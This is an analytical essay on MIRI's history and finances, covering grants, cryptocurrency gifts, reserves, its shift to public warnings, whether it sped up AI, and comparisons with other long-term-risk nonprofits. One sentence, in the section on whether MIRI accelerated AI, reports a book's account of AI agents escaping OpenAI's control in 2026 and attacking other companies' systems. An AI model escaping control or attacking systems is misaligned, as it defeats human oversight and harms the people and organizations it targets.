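*Logical Induction* (2016), the paper that won over the outside reviewer, continued MIRI's earlier work on probability and logic. It describes how a computer could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before it has time to prove or disprove them. The method treats each probability as the price of a bet and adjusts the prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can win unlimited money while risking only a limited amount.

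One favorable review was a narrow basis for a grant seven times as large as the first. Three months earlier, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI, Daniel Dewey, had written that he found other approaches more promising, such as AI systems that learn to reason from people. But Open Philanthropy was also more willing to fund MIRI because it was now funding more groups in the field, so a grant would look less like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

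In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most new research private by default, which made its work harder to judge. Its public fundraisers brought in $2.5 million in 2017, $951,817 in 2018 and $601,120 in 2019. MIRI named the secrecy as one possible cause of the decline, along with lower cryptocurrency prices and a change in US tax law. Open Philanthropy nevertheless made its largest grant to MIRI two months after the 2019 fundraiser. By then, the annual fundraiser supplied only about 13 percent of the gifts MIRI received.

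### Cryptocurrency and the deficits

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave MIRI $763,970 in the 2017 fundraiser, almost a third of the total. The fundraiser passed its final target four days before the end of the year, according to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017). An anonymous Ethereum investor also gave at least $500,000 that year.

In May 2021, MIRI announced two much larger gifts. An anonymous donor gave $15,592,829 in a cryptocurrency called MKR, and Buterin gave Ether worth $4,378,159. Together they made up 77 percent of the year's donations.

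The table uses MIRI's tax returns up to 2024 and its audited accounts for 2025.

| Year | Income | Gifts and grants | Spending | Net assets at year-end | Months of reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1,127,845 | $1,237,556 | $947,787 | $2,186,119 | 15.9 |
| 2015 | $1,659,357 | $1,584,114 | $1,652,563 | $2,256,838 | 15.3 |
| 2016 | $2,358,852 | $2,277,661 | $1,764,736 | $3,103,359 | 17.5 |
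| 2017 | $5,937,897 | $5,846,451 | $2,123,167 | $7,646,931 | 25.1 |
| 2018 | $5,708,399 | $5,518,515 | $3,660,550 | $8,905,891 | 17.7 |
| 2019 | $4,756,765 | $4,548,281 | $6,050,067 | $8,620,818 | 13.4 |
| 2020 | $7,839,756 | $7,629,217 | $7,715,556 | $9,558,726 | 16.9 |
| 2021 | $25,558,423 | $25,771,321 | $6,805,494 | $29,612,703 | 66.7 |
| 2022 | $1,906,891 | $1,598,557 | $5,329,275 | $23,759,962 | 41.4 |
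| 2023 | $1,863,044 | $1,200,992 | $6,882,810 | $19,657,902 | 36.2 |
| 2024 | $1,534,913 | $595,907 | $6,508,701 | $15,242,215 | 23.9 |
| 2025 | $4,582,028 | $2,289,956 | $7,655,642 | $12,369,862 | 18.6, on an $8 million budget |

MIRI's deficits after 2021 were less serious than they appear. MIRI counted the whole MKR gift as income in 2021, but the donor let it spend no more than $2.5 million a year through 2024 and the rest from 2025, so some of the later deficits came from spending money it had already counted as income. From 2021 to 2024 as a whole, MIRI took in about $5.3 million more than it spent. The early institute had increased its spending whenever its income rose, but after the gift, annual spending stayed below its 2020 level until the end of 2025, probably partly because of the donor's limit.

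Gifts in 2024, however, were the lowest since 2009 and covered only 9 percent of spending. MIRI was hardly asking for money at the time, since it held no formal fundraiser between 2019 and 2025. It had planned one for 2024, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024), but still had just over two years of reserves.

The figures for 2025 are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025* counts gains on investments that MIRI had not yet sold, which the income line of a tax return leaves out. Investments earned $1,788,151 that year, 39 percent of all income. MIRI also used the last $6.1 million that donors had reserved for later years, so by 2026 it needed new supporters.

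### From research to public warnings

MIRI's leaders began to doubt their plans several years before the money ran down. In 2017 they decided that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and MIRI added research that involved more engineering. By the end of 2020, this research had progressed slowly. MIRI writes that its leaders became pessimistic about their own research and the rest of the field.

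The success of ChatGPT in 2023 created a much larger audience for warnings about AI. The following year, MIRI decided to prioritize policy and communications over research, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI now wants all development of advanced AI to stop until someone works out how to make it safe.

MIRI says that it failed in its first two decades. It states that companies are on course to build smarter-than-human AI before anyone solves the alignment problem, and that human extinction is the likely result. Admitting this failure also supports MIRI's current appeal for donations, because people have more reason to give when the danger is greater. Many AI researchers think extinction is much less likely than MIRI does.

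MIRI's spending on research fell from $3.2 million in 2024 to $1.8 million in 2025, while its spending on outreach rose from $1.8 million to $3.8 million. Its advertising bill rose from $250 to $350,309. Much of this went to promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025, which reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI received $377,593 from book sales and royalties that year, but the book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

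MIRI grew from five full-time staff at the end of 2013 to 28 employees in 2024, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 in 2011, but ProPublica lists his pay as $188,233 in 2022 and $599,970 in 2024, slightly more than all the gifts MIRI received that year. MIRI could afford such a budget only because of its reserves from 2021.

Malo Bourgon, who joined as part of Muehlhauser's small staff, is now chief executive. Soares is president, and IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026) reports that he has stopped saving for old age because he thinks AI could kill everyone within a decade. One of MIRI's two main teams communicates with the public, and the other works on governance, including a draft international agreement to halt superintelligence development and ways to check that countries obey it. In 2026, MIRI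 also started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis.

MIRI's newest campaign, made with a partner called Don't Panic, imitates the terms and conditions that people accept without reading. The website, *Do not accept*, lists seven things that AI companies have supposedly signed the public up for, starting with AI systems that escape human control. In a November 2026 LessWrong post, *rcc's Shortform*, rcc objected that the campaign's film never defines superintelligence or explains why it would threaten anyone. Another reader thought the film was fine because many people already distrust AI companies. The film's views are easy to count, but it will be hard to tell whether it helped get governments to agree to stop a profitable industry, as MIRI needs them to.

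### New donors and old ones

In December 2025, MIRI (2025) asked donors for $6 million. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026 and wanted two years of expenses in reserve. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker funded largely by Jaan Tallinn, promised to match the first $1.6 million.

About 350 donors gave $1.8 million to MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, nearly a third of it on the last day of the year. With the match, the total was $3.4 million, or 57 percent of the target. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) calls this MIRI's best fundraiser ever. That claim depends on counting the match, since the 2017 drive raised $2.5 million with much less matching money. But 195 of the donors were new, a good result for an organization that had just changed its purpose and had not held a drive for six years.

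An anonymous Ethereum investor then gave $2.9 million, and Moskovitz gave $10 million. Their gifts made up 79 percent of the $16.3 million from the drive and these two gifts combined. The matching grant supplied 10 percent and the 350 other donors 11 percent. MIRI says its reserves roughly tripled. It had expected to hold $10 million at the end of 2025, so the $16.3 million would bring the total to $26.3 million, enough for more than three years at the planned rate of spending.

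The institute continued to rely on a few large donors, but the sums were larger. MIRI received $57.8 million in gifts between 2014 and 2024, and about 60 percent of that came from the four Open Philanthropy grants, the MKR gift and Buterin's two large donations. In 2010, Thiel had supplied about a third of the institute's gifts.

More than a year passed between the end of Thiel's support and the first Open Philanthropy grant that Timelines records, and ordinary donors covered much of the gap. Some later gifts came from people who had already funded the institute. The Open Philanthropy grants and the 2026 gift both came mostly from Moskovitz's fortune. Tallinn had backed a matching drive in 2010, and his money was probably behind much of the 2025 match. Edwin Evans, a donor since at least 2004, was still on the board in 2024 and gave in the 2025 drive.

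Donors now have many more alternatives than in 2012, when Muehlhauser could argue that no equally good organization existed. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked for concrete reasons why a rational funder should choose MIRI over other groups working on the same danger. An employee replied with a personal opinion instead of an official position.

### Other centers

The institute influenced several of those groups, most clearly through Tallinn, who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. According to a source that Timelines quotes, he names MIRI as a key influence on his views about the risks of AI. He had also helped fund the institute before co-founding either organization, which supports this account.

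The physicist Max Tegmark also helped found the Future of Life Institute. The same chronology quotes a claim that the Singularity Summit played "a key causal role" in getting him interested and in the new institute's creation. This evidence is weaker because it relies on someone else's account of what changed Tegmark's mind. But he was already a well-known scientist, the kind of person the Summit gave the Singularity Institute a reason to approach.

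In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held the Puerto Rico conference that Karnofsky heard about. Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Soares attended, and Soares later called it the turning point at which leading academics began to focus on the risks of AI. MIRI had also contributed substantially to Bostrom's book, although Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence since before MIRI existed. The conference and the book both helped change Karnofsky's mind, and both came partly from MIRI's work and contacts. They persuaded him after years of direct argument had failed, probably because he could see how people outside MIRI's circle reacted.

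The institute also gave early experience to several people who later did related work elsewhere. Muehlhauser went to Open Philanthropy. Paul Christiano, who spent a week on MIRI's mathematics in 2012, later led research on AI alignment at OpenAI. Amy Willey, who caught the 2009 theft and produced the Summits, later organized some of the effective altruism movement's main conferences. Each of them might have found similar work without the institute, but few other places offered such experience at the time.

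### Did it speed up AI?

The institute's most awkward legacy may be its help to the companies it now wants to stop. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the institute's August 2010 Summit, just after starting DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build general AI. Hassabis has said they went partly in the hope of meeting Thiel. They met him at a party at his house, where Hassabis got his attention by talking about chess. Thiel's investment firm became one of DeepMind's first large backers, and Google bought the company in 2014.

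Google's lead was one of the reasons Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others gave for founding OpenAI in 2015. Earlier that year, Altman had recommended Bostrom's book to his readers. In 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to accelerate general AI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

Anthropic has similar connections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined Karnofsky and Tallinn's first phone call about the institute in 2011, and met MIRI's staff with Karnofsky in 2013. Tallinn led Anthropic's first major investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Two of MIRI's most important funders have invested in a company whose main work MIRI wants to halt. The phone call proves little about what influenced Amodei, but the investments show that people who accepted the institute's warnings could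 still support building powerful AI. Some decided that if others were going to build it anyway, careful people should build it first.

One reply to Altman is that AI would have advanced about as fast without the institute. DeepMind already existed, and its talented, determined founders might have found another investor within months. From 2012, neural networks began to beat older methods at recognizing images, which gave large technology companies a commercial reason to spend heavily on AI. Altman also had a motive for his remark, since it embarrassed a prominent critic of his company.

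That reply is strong for AI as a whole but weaker for DeepMind. Few investors in 2010 would have considered a company that had no product and promised general AI, but Thiel had spent years around people who took the idea seriously. Even a delay of a year or two might have changed which companies led the field.

Others defend the institute by arguing that its warnings made the leading companies more careful than they would have been. All three have employed people to work on safety, and several of their founders discussed the danger before they had dangerous products to sell. MIRI can't rely much on this defense, because it now argues that any company that builds superintelligence with current methods will kill everyone, however careful it is. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, September 2026) describes how AI agents escaped from OpenAI's control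 in the summer of 2026 and attacked other companies' systems.

MIRI also claims a central role in creating the field of AI alignment. It reached future safety researchers through the same essays, conferences and introductions that reached some founders and investors, so it can't easily take credit for influencing the researchers while denying any influence on the founders and investors. Even after the institute gave up its original aim of hastening smarter-than-human AI, it ran a conference where people who still held that aim could meet investors.

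## Comparable organizations and research on nonprofit survival

The institute survived with low costs, a founder who stayed and a few patient donors. This does not prove that these factors caused its survival, because groups that closed may have had them too. Comparing the institute with other organizations, including some that failed, guards against this survivorship bias.

Three groups had interests close to the institute's: the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology; Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford; and the Lifeboat Foundation, an American charity concerned with threats to human survival.

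| Group | Active | Income | Staff | Backers | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | Conferences since 1989 | $155,235 in 2011 | No employees in 2013 | Donors its returns do not name | Still operating, with income of $9.4 million in 2024 |
| Lifeboat Foundation | Tax returns since at least 2007 | About $50,000 in 2011 | Mainly its president | Donors its returns do not name | Still operating in 2011 |
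| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 to 2024 | About $711,000 in 2008–09 | A director and three salaried researchers at first, about 40 people at its peak | An Oxford research school, an insurer, private donors and later Open Philanthropy | Closed in April 2024 |

### Two smaller charities

Foresight had much less money than the Singularity Institute in 2011, but its finances were much safer. According to ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*, it ended the year with a surplus of $74 and net assets of $300,237. Those assets could cover almost 24 months at its 2012 rate of spending, while the Singularity Institute had enough for less than four months.

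Foresight could build such a reserve because it cost little to run. Its tax return for 2013 lists three board members, no employees and $10,000 in pay, all of it to a former president. Its conferences and other educational work cost $79,091 that year and brought in $24,065, so they depended on donors more than the Singularity Summit did.

Gifts to Foresight more than quadrupled in 2013, to $761,037, and produced a surplus of $604,807. The group lost $292,489 over the next three years, which it covered from that surplus. Its income began to grow quickly in 2021. Foresight's income was about a sixth of the institute's in 2011 and about six times MIRI's in 2024.

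The Lifeboat Foundation was smaller still. In 2010, it received about $36,000 in donations and spent $25,000 on contractors and $6,500 on rent, which left about $10,000 in savings. Its president, Eric Klien, reported working 60 hours a week without pay. The foundation's 2011 return lists about $29,800 in pay for him, or 59 percent of its income.

A charity like this can last as long as one person is willing to run it. The institute was in much the same position in 2002. Later it spent far more than either of these groups and held thinner reserves than Foresight, so low costs do not fully explain how it survived from 2009 to 2011. It also needed large donors to give again each year.

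### The university group that closed

James Martin, a wealthy supporter of Oxford, paid for the Future of Humanity Institute's first three years through the university research school that now bears his name. According to Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, 60 percent of the institute's money up to 2016 came from the Martin School, 20 percent from the insurer Amlin and 20 percent from private donors. Sandberg worked there for most of its existence and warns that his history is not unbiased.

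The group still depended on individual donors even though it was part of a university. In the 2008–09 academic year, one unnamed philanthropist gave it £161,308. About half its budget came from the Martin School and half from donations, so this person supplied roughly 35 percent of the total. By comparison, Thiel's $250,000 was 27 percent of the Singularity Institute's income in 2010.

Sandberg recalls that in the group's early years, members sometimes worked on less relevant subjects to pay the bills and felt strong pressure to write papers that other scholars would recognize. The Singularity Institute's researchers had more freedom but less reason to make their work clear to specialists.

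Open Philanthropy later gave the Oxford group £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was then the largest donation in the history of the university's Faculty of Philosophy. But the Faculty had too few administrators to hire people quickly, and in 2020 it stopped the group from hiring or raising funds at all. Much of the 2018 grant remained unspent. Senior and junior researchers left, and in late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of those who remained. The group closed on 16 April 2024.

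Sandberg describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". An administrator at the Future of Humanity Institute once counted 308 emails about getting a small grant into its account after the funder and the university had both approved it. The institute also blamed "administrative headwinds" in its closing statement. These accounts come from one side of the dispute, and the Faculty may have had reasons they omit. Sandberg admits that the group invested too little in university politics and several times misjudged how colleagues would take its messages.

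Because the institute was independent, no host university could freeze its hiring. It could also do things that a philosophy faculty would probably have resisted, such as employing a researcher with no degree or putting a recent intern in charge. But it lacked a university finance office, which might have noticed the theft sooner.

Some of the Oxford group's work continued after it closed. Its largest team, which studied AI governance, had left the university in 2021 to escape the Faculty's restrictions and become an independent organization. Sandberg also found some consolation in the closure, since organizations can lose their purpose and keep using resources that others could use better.

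### What they produced

In *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, LessWrong member Kaj Sotala (2011) tried to work out whether the Singularity Institute or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made better use of donations. Sotala took the Oxford group's figures from its own report and collected the Singularity Institute's mostly from its blog.

| | Singularity Institute | Future of Humanity Institute |
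|---|---|---|
| Publications | 15 papers | 22 selected journal articles and 34 book chapters |
| Citations by 2011 | 1 | 59 for the journal articles |
| Funding | $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009 | About $711,000 from October 2008 to September 2009 |
| Staff | Three people on salaries in 2008 and 2009 | Two researchers for half of the period |
| Other work | Three Summits, 27 visiting fellows, and LessWrong, with more than a million visitors | 95 lectures, about 100 media appearances, and advice to 23 groups or events |

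The difference in money was too small to explain the difference in publications. In 2009, the Oxford group had about 13 percent more money than the institute, but over the whole period it published at least 56 articles and chapters, while the institute published 15 papers. The Oxford group also spent some of its income on university charges and academic conferences.

Citations are a weaker guide. One Oxford article on improving people's mental abilities received 39 of the 59 citations, and a draft of it had been online since 2006. Several of the other publications had little to do with threats to human survival. The count also leaves out Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, about a million words in total, which Sotala wrote may have had more influence than all the papers from both groups.

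Sotala thought the Oxford group's record "a lot more impressive overall", though less focused on AI. An institute employee replied that the two organizations complemented each other because the university could provide credibility and the institute could try stranger things. Another reader had considered giving to Oxford but found that an American would have to go through a separate charity and write in the group's name, so he kept his existing plans.

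The group with the better academic record later closed. The 2008–2010 figures can't explain a closure fourteen years later, but they make it hard to argue that the institute survived because it did better research.

### The missing failures

The Extropy Institute, a closely related organization whose mailing list had brought Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins together, closed in 2006 after its board decided that its mission was essentially complete. It had helped start a movement and had a committed community, but a loyal following was not enough to keep a group like this going. However, closing because the board believes the work is finished is different from running out of money.

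Other failures are hard to find because small groups leave few records, and one that collapses may file nothing. The Center for Effective Philanthropy notes that more than 275,000 American nonprofits lost their tax exemption in 2011 for not complying with new IRS rules. Many had probably stopped work years before. Any short-lived groups with plans like the institute's could be among them, and nobody writing about its survival would think to look for them.

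Counts of larger organizations can mistake other changes for closures. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Vital Records* explains that many apparent deaths are mergers, splits or changes of legal form, and gives the example of a family foundation that became two when its founders divorced. Similarly, someone tracking only names might conclude that the Singularity Institute died in 2013, although the same corporation continued as MIRI. Searing (2020), in *Life, Death, and Zombies*, compared eight nonprofits and argued that researchers had used inconsistent definitions of closure.

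Charities large enough to appear in tax data usually survive. Henson, in *The Survival of Nonprofits in the United States*, studied 110,758 nonprofits from 1998 to 2003 and counted 1,857 failures, or 1.7 percent. At that six-year rate, fewer than 4 percent would fail in thirteen years. The risk for a new and unusual charity is surely higher, since most charities in the data were already established. Even so, the institute's thirteen years of survival are less remarkable than its crises make them seem.

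### Signs of financial weakness

In 1965, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that new organizations are more likely to fail than old ones. Their members have to learn unfamiliar jobs and work with people they do not know or trust, and they lack established relationships with the people they serve. The institute had all these problems, and the theft came to light only in its tenth year, so age alone had not given it the habits of an established organization.

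Later researchers looked for warning signs in charities' accounts. In 1991, the economists Howard Tuckman and Cyril Chang proposed four. Hung (2019) explains the reasoning behind them in *Knowledge Advancement in Nonprofit and Public Management Research*. A charity with a surplus can better survive a bad year, one with larger net assets can borrow more easily, and one with several sources of income can replace a loss from one of them. Less intuitively, Tuckman and Chang thought low administrative costs were a weakness, because a charity with little administration has to cut its services when money runs short.

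They ranked organizations against each other rather than setting fixed danger levels, and counted one as at risk if it was among the worst fifth on any measure. Three of the measures can be calculated from the totals in the tax returns, but ProPublica's summaries don't separate administrative costs.

| Measure | Calculation | Institute, 2011 | Foresight, 2011 | Institute, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
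| Operating margin | Income minus spending, divided by income | −1.0% | 0.0% | 59% |
| Net assets | Net assets divided by income | 45% | 193% | 103% |
| Concentration of income | The sum of each source's squared share | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

The institute's concentration figure for 2011 was 0.58. Gifts were 70 percent of its income and program revenue was 30 percent, and the figure is the sum of the squared shares (0.70² + 0.30²). A charity with only one source of income would score 1, and one with many equal sources would score close to 0. The institute's other income that year was $11, too little to affect the result.

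Foresight looks safer than the institute on all three measures in 2011. But after its good year in 2013, its margin was −38 percent in 2014, −48 percent in 2015 and −45 percent in 2016, all much worse than the institute's −1.0 percent. Foresight survived because it had saved most of the money from 2013. One year's margin is therefore not enough to tell whether a charity is collapsing or spending an earlier gift as planned.

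#### Why 0.58 misses the largest donor

The concentration index treats all gifts as a single source, so it would be 0.58 whether one person had given all $664,211 of the institute's gifts in 2011 or about 6,600 people had given $100 each. Losing one donor would be a disaster in the first case and almost unnoticeable in the second. If each donor counted as a separate source, gifts would add 0.49 to the index in the first case and nearly nothing in the second.

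*The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research* (Chikoto, Ling and Neely, 2016) gives a similar example. One organization receives $1, $49 and $50 from three sources, and another receives $25, $25 and $50. If a researcher combines the first two sources, both organizations score 0.50. If the researcher keeps all three separate, the first organization scores 0.49 and the second 0.375, which shows that the second is more diversified.

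They then tested versions of the index with three, four, seven and thirteen types of income on 103,701 nonprofits. Combining types often made the relationship between concentration and financial health look weaker than it was. But even the version with thirteen types would not have separated Thiel from the institute's other donors, because it groups income by kind, not by donor.

*The crowding‐out effect within government funding* (2019) found that the nonprofits it studied tended to receive less from other government funders when they received more from their main one. Something similar could happen with private donors if small supporters decide that a rich backer has already met the need. Matching drives like Thiel's are one way to avoid this.

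The concentration figure of 0.58 also counts the Summit's income before costs. If 10 percent of the conference's 2011 income was left after costs, it contributed about $28,000 to the institute's other work. Counting only that amount along with the gifts raises the concentration figure to 0.92.

### Do the warning signs work?

Tests of the measures have had mixed results. Hager (2001), in *Financial vulnerability among arts organizations*, found that they showed promise for predicting which arts nonprofits would close, but did not work for every kind. A museum and a theater company have such different costs and income that the same ratio may mean different things for them. An institute that studied the long-term future differs from both even more than they differ from each other.

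Henson found that total assets and return on assets (surplus divided by assets) had the greatest effect on how long nonprofits survived. The number of months of spending a charity could cover from its reserves had no clear effect. This is a reason for caution in judging the institute by its months of reserve, since few charities lose all their income at once, and those with little saved may have donors ready to help.

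Diversified income has attracted the most research. Mark Hager and ChiaKo Hung combined the results of dozens of studies in a 2019 meta-analysis. In the Nonprofit Quarterly article *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, they explain that diversification sometimes helped, sometimes made no difference and sometimes did harm. The studies covered different kinds of nonprofits and measured financial health in different ways, from growth in assets to survival, so they were not all measuring the same effect.

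Hager and Hung also explain why the results might differ. Having several sources of income makes a charity less dependent on any one funder and brings it into contact with more people. But each source takes staff time and expertise, and income from one can reduce income from another. In their example, a museum visitor buys a book that earns the museum $15, feels he has done his part, and ignores an appeal that would have brought in $150. The institute had the same problem with supporters who bought expensive Summit tickets.

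Newer studies have not settled the question. Lu, Shon and Zhang followed American public charities from 2005 to 2015 and used a statistical model to estimate how each characteristic changes an open charity's chance of closing. Charities with several types of income were less likely to close, as were those that earned much of their money from sales and fees. However, *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* reports that diversification harmed the finances of 11,335 emergency nonprofits between 2003 and 2020.

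These results are logically compatible, since an emergency charity can have weaker finances and still stay open. So nobody could have predicted from its mix of income alone whether selling the Summit would make the institute safer.

### Where the institute fits

Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket* reports the common finding that nonprofits that live mainly on donations have less stable finances. It also reports that size matters more than diversification. After MIRI gave up the conference, its yearly income ranged from $1.1 million to $25.6 million, which fits the first finding well. It survived these swings partly because it had become large enough to save a good deal in the best years.

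The same history fits less well with *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* (Mayer and colleagues, 2014), which found that replacing earned income with donations tends to make a nonprofit's income steadier but lower. MIRI's income became higher and much less steady, mainly because of a few very large gifts. The paper's finding is an average across many charities, and it can easily fail to hold for one whose donors include people with new cryptocurrency fortunes.

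The institute's low salaries are harder to judge. They saved money, but Lu and colleagues found that charities that spent very little or very much on pay were more likely to close than those in between. The same was true of spending on fundraising.

By Tuckman and Chang's reasoning, the sale of the Summit both helped and hurt the institute. By the end of 2013, it had a large surplus and net assets of slightly more than a year's income, both signs of strength. But its income had become more concentrated, and most of its non-gift income came from selling assets, which it could not do every year. Without asset sales, the concentration figure for 2013 would have been 0.96.

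The financial measures would also have been little use in predicting the end of the Oxford group, which had millions of pounds in grants that it could not fully spend. Its greatest risk was its relationship with the Faculty, which no financial ratio would show. The institute's greatest risk was its relationship with its largest donors, and a charity's returns do not show whether its donors plan to keep giving.
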